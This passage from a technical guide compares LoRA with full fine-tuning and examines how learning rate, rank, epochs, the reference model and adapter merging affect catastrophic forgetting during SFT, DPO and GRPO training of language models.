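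LoRA can appear to forget less than full fine-tuning because it has learned less. Suppose LoRA gains 8 points on a new task and loses 2 elsewhere, while full fine-tuning gains 10 and loses 3. If full fine-tuning had moved the weights only 80% as far in the same direction, it would have gained about 8 points and lost about 1.9 (0.8² × 3), slightly less than LoRA lost for the same gain.

Liu and colleagues tested this by pretraining GPT-2-small, a small language model, on web text and then training it with SFT on mathematics, general instructions or code. They ran LoRA and full fine-tuning at a range of learning rates and tested checkpoints during training. They measured forgetting by the loss on held-out web text and learning by the loss on held-out task examples. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher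 LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off. When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, they got the same result as Biderman and colleagues.

Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off on Llama-2-7B after one epoch of training on mathematics. This advantage depends on using the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as in pretraining. In SFT, GPT-2 models did best with the optimiser used to pretrain them, whether that was AdamW, the usual choice, or Muon, a newer one. Plain gradient descent caused much more forgetting for the same task performance. Some frontier developers now pretrain with Muon, so a team that fine-tunes all the weights of an open model should find out which optimiser the model's developers used.

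In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used supervised training to teach a model new knowledge. They trained it on benchmark questions it had got wrong and counted how many of its previously correct answers it lost. With full fine-tuning on MMLU questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned 168 answers and lost 188. They report similar forgetting with LoRA, but we can't conclude much about the trade-off between learning and forgetting unless LoRA also learned as much.

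Their analysis suggests why freezing most of the weights isn't enough. They split the dot product of the old and new gradients into each weight's share. Typically, 50% to 75% of the weights had a negative share, meaning that updating them would harm the old answers. When they froze those weights and trained only the rest, the Qwen model still learned 168 answers and lost none. This is close to a best case, because they chose the weights using the same old questions they tested. LoRA also freezes most of the model, but not based on which changes would do harm.

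Liu and colleagues' comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is the only one of these that clearly matches the amount learned, and it favours full fine-tuning. Their result is also consistent with the *CapTrack* finding that a lower rank reduced both forgetting and learning. None of these studies used preference or reward training, so LoRA may still prevent more forgetting there. Until someone shows that it does, the good reasons to use LoRA are practical. It needs far less memory than full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines calculate that each training step takes slightly more than two-thirds as much computation, because LoRA skips the gradient for W.

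### LoRA against other adapters

LoRA has many variants, and some of them promise better retention. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared it with five alternatives:

- **DoRA** learns the length and the direction of each row of the weight matrix separately.
- **PiSSA** starts the adapter from the strongest components of W, and **MiLoRA** starts it from the weakest.
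- **OFT** and **HRA** rotate or reflect W instead of adding something to it.

The study trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code, and an image generator to draw particular objects. LoRA and the methods it was compared with had similar numbers of trainable weights, and each had its own learning rate, chosen for performance on the new task. For the language models, forgetting was measured as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings: four of six in mathematics, both in coding, and three of four with the image generator.

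These are the averages over three runs for Llama trained on code:

| Method | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 50.8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0 | 54.8 | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8 | 56.1 | 0.014 |
| HRA | 35.6 | 55.6 | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8 | 54.1 | 0.023 |
| OFT | 39.0 | 54.4 | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.5 | 53.9 | 0.043 |

The amounts learned are only roughly equal. PiSSA gained the most on HumanEval+, so some of its forgetting may come from learning more. But PiSSA also forgot the most in every complete language-model comparison at the same learning rate and adapter size. Forgetting was small in all cases. Even with PiSSA, the correct next token became only about 4% less likely on average. Qwen forgot even less, but LoRA raised its HumanEval+ score by only one point, so the run had hardly changed the model.

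LoRA's advantage depended on the learning rate. In the mathematics setting with the smallest Qwen model, the learning rate chosen for best task performance was high for LoRA, and LoRA caused more forgetting than any other method.

Plain LoRA is a sensible default, and DoRA is worth trying if the target score matters more than a little extra forgetting. Published claims for other variants warrant caution. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced adapter methods and found that only seven clearly used separate validation data to choose from at least three learning rates for each method. Their own experiments didn't include full fine-tuning, so they can't show whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

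### Intruder dimensions

Some researchers look for signs of forgetting in the weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and outputs the result along one direction. The components with the largest singular values usually affect the output most. According to Li and colleagues, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) found "intruder" directions after LoRA training, which are components of the adapted matrix that don't closely resemble any component of the original.

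Such a direction can be a mix of the original ones. In a 4,096-dimensional layer, an equal mix of all 4,096 original directions has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them. If the adapter adds a strong enough response along that direction, the new component is among the largest in the matrix and affects any input that points even partly along it.

Li and colleagues tested a broader version of the idea. They divided each adapted matrix's components into a dominant, a middle and a weak group, and restored the original directions in one group at a time. Restoring the dominant group reduced forgetting the most, on average, for all six methods. In the largest LoRA adapter for Llama, it removed about half of the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. It also lowered mathematics accuracy by 27 percentage points, although the same edit lowered Qwen's by only one point. In Llama, much of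 what the adapter had learned evidently depended on the same components as the forgetting.

The experiment didn't isolate the effect of intruders, because restoring a group of directions undoes every change to them, including small shifts in the original ones. It also gives little support to methods designed to preserve the shape of the original matrix, such as OFT and HRA. These had no consistent advantage, and plain LoRA approximately preserved that shape too. A large intruder may be a useful warning, but retention tests measure forgetting directly.

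### How much rank a run needs

Thinking Machines' estimate of 320,000 bits for one reward run comes from the form of the update. In policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, the update from one answer is

advantage × gradient of the answer's log-probability

The model wrote the answer itself, so only the advantage brings new information about the reward. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, that is about one bit per answer. The run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, so it supplied about 320,000 bits. Earlier research found that networks can store around 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 3 million parameters of a rank-1 adapter could store 6 million bits, nearly 19 times what the run supplied.

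The estimate is no reason to expect little forgetting. The single bit determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely, but the gradient changes weights throughout the adapter, in directions that depend on the answer's text.

Supervised data contains more information. Thinking Machines estimated roughly one bit per token, so 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would contain up to 5 million bits. In their SFT runs, low-rank adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 kept pace with full fine-tuning until they ran out of capacity, which happened first at the lowest ranks.

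They didn't test DPO, which is probably somewhere in between. The label on a preference pair carries at most one bit, but other models or people often wrote the answers, so the model can also learn from the text. Even so, capacity is unlikely to be a problem. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, the company's training library TRL uses rank 16 by default. On Llama 3.1 8B, that gives the adapter over 40 million parameters, which can store more than 80 million bits. Memorising every token of 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 50 million bits.

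Lowering the rank may not protect much against forgetting in a short run. LoRA multiplies BA by α/r, and BA is the sum of r rank-1 terms, so the adapter computes α times the average of those terms. With α fixed, the expected size of the first update is the same at every rank. Thinking Machines found the early learning curves so similar across ranks that they suspected a bug was keeping the rank setting from taking effect.

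This no longer holds if α changes with the rank. Hugging Face describes α as typically twice the rank, which keeps α/r at 2. The sum then grows with the number of terms, so at the same learning rate a rank-64 adapter initially changes the model about four times as fast as a rank-16 one. A team that compares ranks this way is also comparing step sizes, and may attribute forgetting to the rank when a lower learning rate would have prevented it. Keeping α at 32, as Thinking Machines did, avoids the problem.

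The rank itself may matter more in longer runs. In short exploratory GRPO runs without a KL penalty, on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, divergence rose with rank. A team could start at rank 16, try rank 4 or 8 with the same α, and keep the lower rank only if it reaches the same target score with better retention.

### Which layers to cover

The main weight matrices in a language model's layers are attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. The original LoRA paper put adapters only on attention matrices, and many later projects copied that choice.

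Thinking Machines found that applying LoRA only to the attention layers slows learning. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones didn't help further. They saw the same pattern in SFT on a small dataset and in reward optimisation on mathematics. It also held when they gave each MLP block its own adapter in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks.

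Thinking Machines' tentative explanation is that the layers with the most parameters contribute most to the dot product of two examples' gradients, and so to how much training on one example affects the other. An adapter that covers those layers gives nearly the same dot products as full fine-tuning, so it learns in nearly the same way. If that also holds between a preference prompt and a request to translate French, the adapter should disturb the translation in nearly the same way as full fine-tuning. This is an inference, since Thinking Machines measured only learning, but it is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that LoRA gives no special protection against forgetting.

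Attention-only adapters might forget less only because they learn less. It is simpler to adapt all the linear layers, as Hugging Face suggests for best performance, and to use the learning rate, the length of the run or the objective to limit how much the model changes. If memory is limited, MLP-only adapters are a better choice than attention-only ones.

### Continuing the SFT adapter or starting a new one

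A team that did its SFT with LoRA can keep training that adapter on preferences or rewards, or merge it into W and start a new one. Continuing is convenient because it produces one small file that works with the original model, and a server can hold many such files beside one copy of the base weights. But continuing also puts what the model learned in SFT at more risk.

A rank-1 adapter, which adds b(a·x) to a layer's output for input x, shows why. Let s be a typical SFT input and p a typical preference input, both of length 1, with s·p = 0.3. Suppose SFT has made a equal to s. A preference update to b then changes the output for p in proportion to (a·p)², or 0.09, and the output for s in proportion to (a·p)(a·s), or 0.3. The output for s therefore changes more than three times as much as the output for p, even though the model is training on p. With a new adapter, whose a is random, the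 output for s would on average change only 30% as much as the output for p.

The example counts only the update to B, but the update to A affects the preference input more. A real adapter also has more rows, and many of them are probably still close to their random starting values. The extra damage from continuing should therefore be smaller than the example suggests, but it may not be zero.

Continuing to train an existing adapter also skips the slow start of a new one. In a new adapter, B is zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown. In Thinking Machines' SFT runs, B ended with a larger spectral norm than A, meaning it could stretch an input more. In a continued adapter, changes to both matrices affect the output from the first step, so a learning rate that suits a new adapter may be too high.

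If the team merges instead, it can recover the SFT model exactly by removing the new adapter. A team that continues training the old adapter can also recover the SFT model if it saves a copy first. After merging, a team can still serve the result on the original base model by combining the two adapters. Placing the two B matrices side by side and stacking the two A matrices, with their scaling factors included, turns two rank-16 adapters into one rank-32 adapter that makes the same total change, apart from rounding.

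Merging can itself reduce performance if the team trained the SFT adapter with QLoRA, which saves memory by rounding the frozen weights to about 4 bits each. The adapter learns to work with these rounded weights. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for an old version of TRL (0.7.10), estimates that merging into the original unrounded weights lowers performance by 1% to 2% and also leads to more empty answers. It recommends merging into the rounded weights and storing the result at 16 bits.

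But rounding the merged weights again for another QLoRA run can erase part of what the model learned in SFT. For example, if the available values are 0.02 apart and the adapter raised a weight from 0.120 to 0.124, rounding returns it to 0.120. Before preference training, the team should run its retention tests on the merged model in the exact form that training will use, since preference training can't have caused any loss found at this point.

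### The wrong reference model

In a LoRA run, the trainer can get the reference model's probabilities by switching the adapter off. The `disable_adapter` function in torchtune, a PyTorch training library, exists partly for this purpose. This method works if the frozen weights are those of the model that training started from. If the SFT updates are still in a separate adapter, switching that adapter off gives the model from before SFT.

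If DPO wrongly uses the pre-SFT model as its reference instead of the SFT model, training concentrates on the pairs where SFT and the preferences disagree and largely ignores those where they agree. Suppose SFT raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 40 and the rejected answer's by 10. Relative to the pre-SFT model, the margin is then already 30 when DPO starts. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(3) = 0.049, and the gradient from this pair is about a tenth of what it would be with the SFT model as the reference. If SFT instead raised the rejected answer by 40 and the chosen one by 10, the loss starts at 3.05 and the gradient is almost twice what it would be.

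The error has a more direct effect in reward optimisation, because the KL penalty pulls the model towards the reference. Suppose SFT taught a model to answer certain prompts in JSON, raising the probability from 5% to 99%. The divergence from the model before SFT is then about 2.9 on those prompts. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, returning to the old behaviour would reduce the penalty by about 0.15. Unless answering in JSON raises the reward by more than that, the objective favours forgetting it. Raising the coefficient to protect what the model learned in SFT would strengthen the pull towards the old behaviour.

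Whether a team runs into this error depends on its software. In TRL 0.7.10, if the user didn't supply a reference model, the trainer switched the adapter off to get one. In the development version that followed release 1.10, the default reference is the model as it was before DPO training started, and the trainer supports continuing an existing adapter, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation. Old tutorials and other libraries may still use the base model as the reference.

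These set-ups give the right reference:

| Set-up | How to do it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, then train a new adapter | Load the SFT adapter, call `merge_and_unload`, and pass the merged model to the TRL trainer with a new `peft_config`. Leave `ref_model` empty. | Merging a QLoRA adapter can lose some of the SFT learning. |
| Continue the SFT adapter in current TRL | Load the adapter with `is_trainable=True` and pass the model without a `peft_config`. Leave `ref_model` empty. | Training can overwrite the SFT learning directly. |
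| Continue it in TRL 0.7.10 | Load the same adapter twice, and name one copy for training and the other as the reference. | It needs memory for a second adapter, and current TRL no longer lists the `ref_adapter_name` argument. |
| Keep two copies of the whole model | Load the SFT adapter into both, and train only one. | It takes about twice the memory for weights. |

Merging the SFT adapter into the base model first is the safest choice for most teams, because the reference is then correct even in software that just switches the adapter off. It also helps teams that use PPO and train the reward model as another adapter on the same base, which saves memory but which Hugging Face still calls experimental. The reward and PPO adapters must share the same base weights, so the team should merge the SFT adapter before training either.

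The first training step shows whether the reference model is set up correctly. Before any update, the model and its reference should be identical, so the standard DPO loss should be 0.693, and TRL's `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` should both be zero, apart from rounding. In a reward run, the KL divergence should be zero. TRL normally logs an average over ten steps, which can hide the first step's values, so the team should turn on `logging_first_step`. If the first loss is 0.05 or 3, the team should stop the run and fix the reference before changing any other setting.

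## Setting the learning rate and the number of epochs

A LoRA run with the correct reference model can still change the model too much. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the number of epochs (passes over the data) sets how many steps the run takes. In one set of supervised experiments, raising the learning rate fivefold lowered three models' scores on general tests by almost half, while raising their scores on the task they were learning by about two points.

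### From the size of the dataset to the size of the change

The batch size is the number of preference pairs used for each update. If eight GPUs each process four pairs, twice, before every update, the batch size is 64. With 60,000 pairs, an epoch then takes 60,000 / 64 = 937.5 steps, rounded up to 938 because the last batch is half full. At a batch size of 32, it would take 1,875 steps.

Most trainers use AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whether the gradient is large or small. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight would move by about 0.0094 over 938 steps if every step went in the same direction. If the directions were random, the steps would mostly cancel, and the weight would typically end up about 0.0003 from where it started. In real training, the distance a weight moves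 is somewhere between these two values.

The factor α/r multiplies the product of B and A. Thinking Machines show that the size of the first updates depends on the product of α, the learning rate for B and the scale of A's random starting values. Doubling α therefore doubles the first change to the model unless the team also halves the learning rate. Even then, the two runs differ later because the lower rate slows the change in A. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, A's entries start at around 0.016. At a learning rate of 0.0001, they need at least 156 steps to change by their own size, or 312 at half that rate.

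The effect of β is less direct. In DPO, a higher β multiplies every gradient at the start of the run, but AdamW divides the increase out, so the first steps are about as long as with a lower β. Later, β determines how soon a pair that the model has learned loses influence relative to the others. In reward optimisation, β weights a KL term that pulls the model back towards the reference model, so it also changes the direction of the steps.

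The total distance matters because forgetting grows roughly with the square of the change in the weights. Qiao and Mahdavi (2025), in *Merge before Forget*, prove a related limit for a single adapter that learns several supervised tasks in turn. If the model responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights, the loss on an old task can rise by at most a constant times the distance between the adapter's weights after that task and its current weights. A short distance therefore guarantees little forgetting, but a long one may also cause little if the change lies in directions that don't affect the old task.

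### Half the rate or half the epochs

Suppose the team plans two epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002, then decides that the run is too aggressive. It can halve the rate or drop an epoch:

| | Original plan | Half the rate | Half the epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Steps | 1,876 | 1,876 | 938 |
| Movement of a weight if all steps agree | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
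| Typical movement if steps are random | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| Times the model sees each pair | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Halving the learning rate or cutting the epochs from two to one halves the movement that comes from steps in the same direction. Halving the rate removes more of the random movement, which doesn't improve the target test score and can still disturb old abilities. The harm from the length of individual steps grows with the square of the learning rate, so over the whole run, halving the rate leaves a quarter of that harm and halving the epochs leaves half. But the half-rate run takes twice as much computation as the one-epoch run, because it goes over every pair a second time.

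Many runs lower the learning rate during training, which makes their length harder to interpret. If the rate falls linearly to zero, 75% of the total movement happens in the first half of the run. A checkpoint from the middle of a two-epoch run has therefore moved about one and a half times as far as the final model from a separate one-epoch run with the same starting rate.

Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting only up to a point. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), tiny models with 6 million parameters learned English and then trained on Spanish at different rates until they all reached the same loss. Lower rates preserved more English, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps needed and brought no further benefit.

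### What a higher rate costs

Many reports of severe forgetting after SFT may partly reflect learning rates that were too high. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, a study published at the ICLR 2026 conference, trained three models on about 10,000 medical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes. The main runs used ordinary SFT on all the weights, and the training answers included the reasoning. The table gives accuracy on new calculations, then the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, all in percent:

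| Learning rate | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 49.5 / 62.0 | 54.8 / 78.4 | 55.9 / 67.3 | 53.4 / 69.2 |
| 0.000005 | 54.6 / 33.4 | 57.8 / 54.3 | 55.1 / 26.6 | 55.8 / 38.1 |

On average, the higher rate gained 2.4 points on the calculations and lost 31.2 on the general tests. Gemma got worse at both.

Lower rates also gave a better trade-off when the models learned to judge how well a product matches a shopper's search, except when they were trained on labels without reasoning. In that case, 0.000005 did about as well as 0.000001. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that each token to which the model assigns a low probability causes a large change in the weights, and a label contains few such tokens, while reasoning written by someone else contains many.

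Their theory puts an upper limit on how much general ability a model can lose while making a fixed gain Δ on the new task:

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here λ is the size of each step, and the constants k₁ and k₂ depend mostly on how strongly unlikely tokens push. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. Suppose the first term is 2 and the second is 8. Halving the step lowers the upper limit from 10 to 6, and halving it again lowers it to 4, but it stays above 2 however small the step is. This matches the diminishing returns in the English and Spanish experiment, though an upper limit doesn't predict the actual loss.

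The theory also suggests that preference pairs written by other models need a lower learning rate than pairs written by the model being trained, because they contain more tokens that are unlikely under that model. The study did not test this, since all of its training was supervised.

Lin and colleagues also propose token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which directly reduces the influence of unlikely tokens. It multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model currently gives the token and τ is the median token loss in the batch. With τ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.01. A minimum weight ensures that even the least likely tokens contribute to the loss. As the model learns to give some unlikely tokens higher probabilities, their weights rise.

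At the higher learning rate, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered accuracy on the calculations from 55.8% to 54.2%. But ordinary SFT at the lower rate scored 69.2% on general ability and 53.4% on the calculations, so lowering the rate preserved much more general ability than reweighting the tokens did. At the lower rate, TALR raised the general score by 2.5 points and lowered accuracy on the calculations by 3.3 points. A team could apply TALR's token weights to an SFT term added to DPO, but it should lower the learning rate first.

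The study's LoRA results are hard to use. LoRA apparently ran at the same two learning rates as full fine-tuning. Those rates are far too low for LoRA, and it reached only 18.1% and 26.6% on the calculations. Gemma's general score with LoRA was 12.41% at both rates, while the other methods scored much higher at the lower rate. The cause seems more likely to be a fault in the set-up or the answer format than forgetting. The study also left out larger models and gives no rule for choosing a rate.

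### The same loss by a different route

A lower learning rate might reduce forgetting only because the model learns less. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, controlled for this by comparing models at the same training loss. They trained four models with 1 billion parameters on the chosen answers from Anthropic-HH, a public preference dataset. They used SFT rather than DPO and appear to have trained all the weights. At any given training loss, models trained at higher rates did worse on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

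To find out why, Rofin and colleagues measured how far training had rotated the models' internal representations. The rotation from a single step grew in proportion to the step's length, but the improvement in the loss grew more slowly. For example, a short step might rotate the representations by 1 unit and lower the loss by 8, while a step twice as long rotates them by 2 units but lowers the loss by only 12. Two short steps, with the gradient recomputed before the second, might lower the loss by nearly 16 for the same 2 units of rotation.

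The difference between learning rates appeared early in training. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, the models lost general ability quickly at the start and then stayed fairly stable. If preference training behaves similarly, training for fewer epochs may not prevent the loss caused by a high learning rate, because the loss happens early.

The safe rate also depends on the starting model. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that this coincided with a rise in sharpness, which is how much small random changes to the weights alter the predictions. Sharper checkpoints of the same model forgot more at the same fine-tuning rate. This evidence is correlational, and when they continued pretraining one model for 2,000 steps, with and without lowering the rate, its sharpness changed similarly in both runs. Still, a team that switches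 to a new base model should repeat its search for a learning rate, even if the new model is the same size.

Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning with the smallest learning rate that doesn't compromise performance on the new task. They compared models by training loss rather than by performance on new prompts, so a team can't work out that rate from their results. In the *CapTrack* adapter runs, a lower rate reduced learning as well as forgetting.

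### Ten times the full fine-tuning rate

A learning rate from a full fine-tuning recipe is usually too low for LoRA. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times that for full fine-tuning. They tried a range of rates for both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models, with SFT on Tülu 3, and the formula they fitted to the results gave a ratio of 9.8. They found roughly the same ratio in reward optimisation on mathematics problems.

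The current documentation for Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training service, repeats the rule that LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Its *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly. Tinker's function for looking up the ratio between the two learning rates currently returns 10 for every model.

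Nobody has a good explanation for the ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines tried to derive it and got the model's width divided by 2α. For a width of 4,096 and α = 32, that is 64, far from the ratio they measured. The ratio also seems to depend on the length of the run. They report anecdotal evidence that a ratio of around 15 worked better in runs of under about 100 steps, possibly because B starts at zero and takes time to grow.

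Thinking Machines picked the best learning rate in these experiments by lowest loss or highest reward. It didn't run DPO or test what the models had forgotten. The tenfold rule therefore only converts a learning rate between full fine-tuning and LoRA, and if the original rate causes forgetting, the converted one probably will too. The results also don't show whether LoRA protects old abilities, which is still disputed.

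In the reward experiments, LoRA had a wider range of good learning rates than full fine-tuning. Several rates gave about the same reward, so a team that wants to limit forgetting can use the lowest of them and lose almost no reward.

Tuning the learning rate may also be a better use of computation than trying LoRA variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (ICML 2026) observes that reported gains from variants often come from experiments with fixed or narrowly tuned hyperparameters. It compares nine variants with plain LoRA after extensive searches over learning rate, batch size, rank and training length, and concludes that plain LoRA may be enough.

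### How the rate should change with rank

A team that changes the rank may also need to change the learning rate, depending on what it does with α. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, derived the relationship for a simplified optimiser that moves every weight by exactly the learning rate. For the usual starting point, with A random and B zero, their result amounts to

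η ∝ 1 / √(nα)

where η is the best learning rate and n is the width of the model. The rank matters only through α. If the team keeps α at 32, the best rate is about the same at every rank. If it keeps α/r at 2, going from rank 16 to rank 64 raises α from 32 to 128, and the best rate halves.

Halving the learning rate is enough to offset a fourfold increase in α later in the run. By then, both A and B have moved by amounts proportional to the learning rate, so the effect of their product grows with the square of the rate. The first update, however, is proportional to α times the learning rate, so keeping its size constant would take a quarter of the rate.

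Experiments broadly agreed with the theory. In SFT on several language and vision models, the best learning rate fell as the rank rose when α/r was constant, but stayed within about a factor of two when α was constant. In GRPO with Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, the best rate was also nearly the same at every rank when α was constant. Rates well below or well above the best one lowered the final reward in that experiment, and a poor choice made training take two to four times as long.

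The formula assumes the usual initialization, where A starts random and B starts at zero. If B starts random and A starts at zero, the best learning rate for LoRA is about the same as for full fine-tuning, and the tenfold rule doesn't apply. A team reusing someone else's recipe should check which matrix starts at zero before converting the rate.

The theory also conflicts with the tenfold rule for wide models. According to Chen, Villar and Hayou, the best LoRA rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the model's width, while the best full fine-tuning rate is inversely proportional to the width. The ratio of the LoRA rate to the full fine-tuning rate should therefore double when the model becomes four times as wide. Thinking Machines looked for such a trend across their 14 models and found none. A factor of two hardly matters when choosing a starting point, because a sweep will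 cover it. Both sources describe which rates work best for learning, but neither tested DPO or retention, so they don't show the rate at which forgetting begins.

### More than one epoch of preference data

DPO keeps training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, because its margin measures only how much the model's preference has changed since training began. If the starting model gives a chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −60, it already prefers the chosen answer, but at first the pair has the same weight in the gradient as one that the model ranks incorrectly.

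The DPO loss never reaches zero, so further training keeps pushing the margin wider. With β = 0.1, a pair has a loss of 0.313 when its margin is 10, 0.049 when it is 30, and 0.007 when it is 50. The model ranks the pair correctly in all three cases, and a reader may notice no improvement in its answers from the first to the last. But the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has widened by 40, which can happen by making both answers less likely.

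The gradient shrinks as the margins grow, and AdamW cancels this only slowly because the running average it divides by changes slowly. If every gradient suddenly shrank to a tenth of its size, then with AdamW's usual settings the updates would be only about 16% of their old length after 1,000 steps, and would take around 7,000 steps to recover almost fully. In a run of one or two epochs, the updates therefore get shorter as the model learns the preference pairs. In a much longer run, they can grow again even though the loss is close to zero, unless the schedule lowers the learning rate.

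In a second epoch, more of each update also comes from pairs that the model has failed to learn. With β = 0.1, a pair whose margin is −20 has about 7.4 times the gradient weight of one whose margin is +20. Some of the unlearned pairs are difficult but correct, and others have the wrong label or contradict the rest of the data. Learning them may require memorising individual answers, which is unlikely to help on new prompts.

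GRPO is less exposed to this problem because the model writes new answers on every pass. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, another epoch trains mainly on prompts the model gets right only some of the time. Long runs are still risky. Phan, Yang and colleagues report in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that open-source reasoning models have lost core abilities such as perception, and warn that models forget foundational skills after prolonged reward training without regularisation.

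That evidence comes from reward training and doesn't isolate the effect of repeating epochs in DPO. One epoch is a sensible default for DPO because even that can do harm, as it did in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. If the model misses its target, the team can separately try a second epoch at the same learning rate and a single epoch at a higher rate, then keep whichever does better on the retention tests.

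### Running the sweep

The sweep is meant to find the lowest learning rate that reaches the target score, and then the fewest steps needed at that rate. The team should first choose the data, batch size, rank, α and β and keep them constant, because changing any of them can shift the best learning rate. It should then train at four learning rates, each about three times the previous one. If the rate stays constant after a short warm-up, checkpoints from one run show what shorter runs would have produced. If the rate decays, the team has to do a separate run for each length.

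Each trial run should be as long as the team's budget allows for the final run. The best LoRA learning rate seems to be higher in short runs, so a sweep of 100-step trials would probably lead to a rate that is too high for 938 steps.

Suppose the team wants its model to win 60% of comparisons against the starting model, and will accept a loss of one point on French translation. A sweep might give these invented results:

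| Learning rate | First checkpoint to reach 60% | Loss on French at that checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | Never (55% at step 938) | 0.1 points |
| 0.00001 | Step 800 | 0.4 points |
| 0.00003 | Step 300 | 1.3 points |
| 0.0001 | Step 100 | 6.0 points |

The team should choose 0.00001 and stop at step 800. The lowest rate preserved the most French, but the model didn't learn enough. The highest rate reached the target soonest but caused far more forgetting. If the losses at 0.00001 and 0.00003 had been too close to tell apart, the faster run would have been reasonable. Before relying on the result, the team should repeat the chosen run with another random seed and test it on prompts not used in the sweep.

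Documentation supplies only some of the starting values. Hugging Face's TRL uses rank 16 by default and Tinker uses 32. The learning rates below are estimates, which come from multiplying rates in published full fine-tuning experiments by ten:

| Setting | DPO with LoRA | GRPO with LoRA | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 16 | 16 | TRL's default |
| α | 32 | 32 | Thinking Machines' experiments, which kept it fixed at every rank |
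| Learning rates to try | 0.000003, 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 | 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003 | Sun and colleagues used 0.000001 for DPO on all weights. Shenfeld and colleagues used 0.00001 to 0.00005 for GRPO. |
| β | 0.1 | 0.05 | Values from the DPO experiments of Razin and colleagues and the GRPO experiments in *Retaining by Doing* |
| Batch size | 32 to 64 pairs | As many groups of answers as memory allows | Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns less well than full fine-tuning from large batches in some SFT runs |
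| Warm-up | First 5% of steps, or 47 out of 938 | First 5% of steps | Chen, Villar and Hayou's experiments |
| Length | One epoch | One pass over the prompts | A cautious default |

The table includes the learning rate of 0.00001 that Sun and colleagues used for DPO, but that run badly damaged Llama's instruction-following. The DPO sweep therefore starts below 0.00001.

A learning rate that is too high usually causes visible problems within the first few hundred steps. The loss jumps around or rises, the KL divergence climbs steeply, or the log-probability of the chosen answers collapses along with that of the rejected ones. The model may start to repeat phrases, write much longer answers or ignore the required format. In GRPO, the reward may rise and then fall sharply. The rate can be too high even when the loss curve is smooth, since a model can learn its preferences smoothly while getting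 worse at something else, such as French. If retention scores drop before the target score has moved much, the team should lower the rate even if the training curves look healthy.

When the learning rate is too low, the DPO loss stays near 0.693. With β = 0.1, a loss of 0.644 corresponds to a margin of only 1, so a run at that loss after 500 steps has barely begun to separate the preferred and rejected answers. In GRPO, the reward stays flat even though some answers in each group are right and others wrong. Retention scores are high in both cases because the model has hardly changed. Before raising the rate, the team should check that the adapter's B matrix is no longer all zeros, since an adapter that the optimiser never updates produces the same flat curves.

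## Mixing general-purpose data into the training

Replay mixes earlier or general-purpose examples into the later training, so a step that harms an ability such as French translation also raises a loss that later steps will reduce. A low learning rate limits how far preference training moves a model, but it doesn't train the model to retain those abilities.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

OpenAI used replay in 2022 to undo the losses that PPO had caused in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the reward objective and maximised

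E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ) + γ E_pretrain[ log π_θ(x) ]

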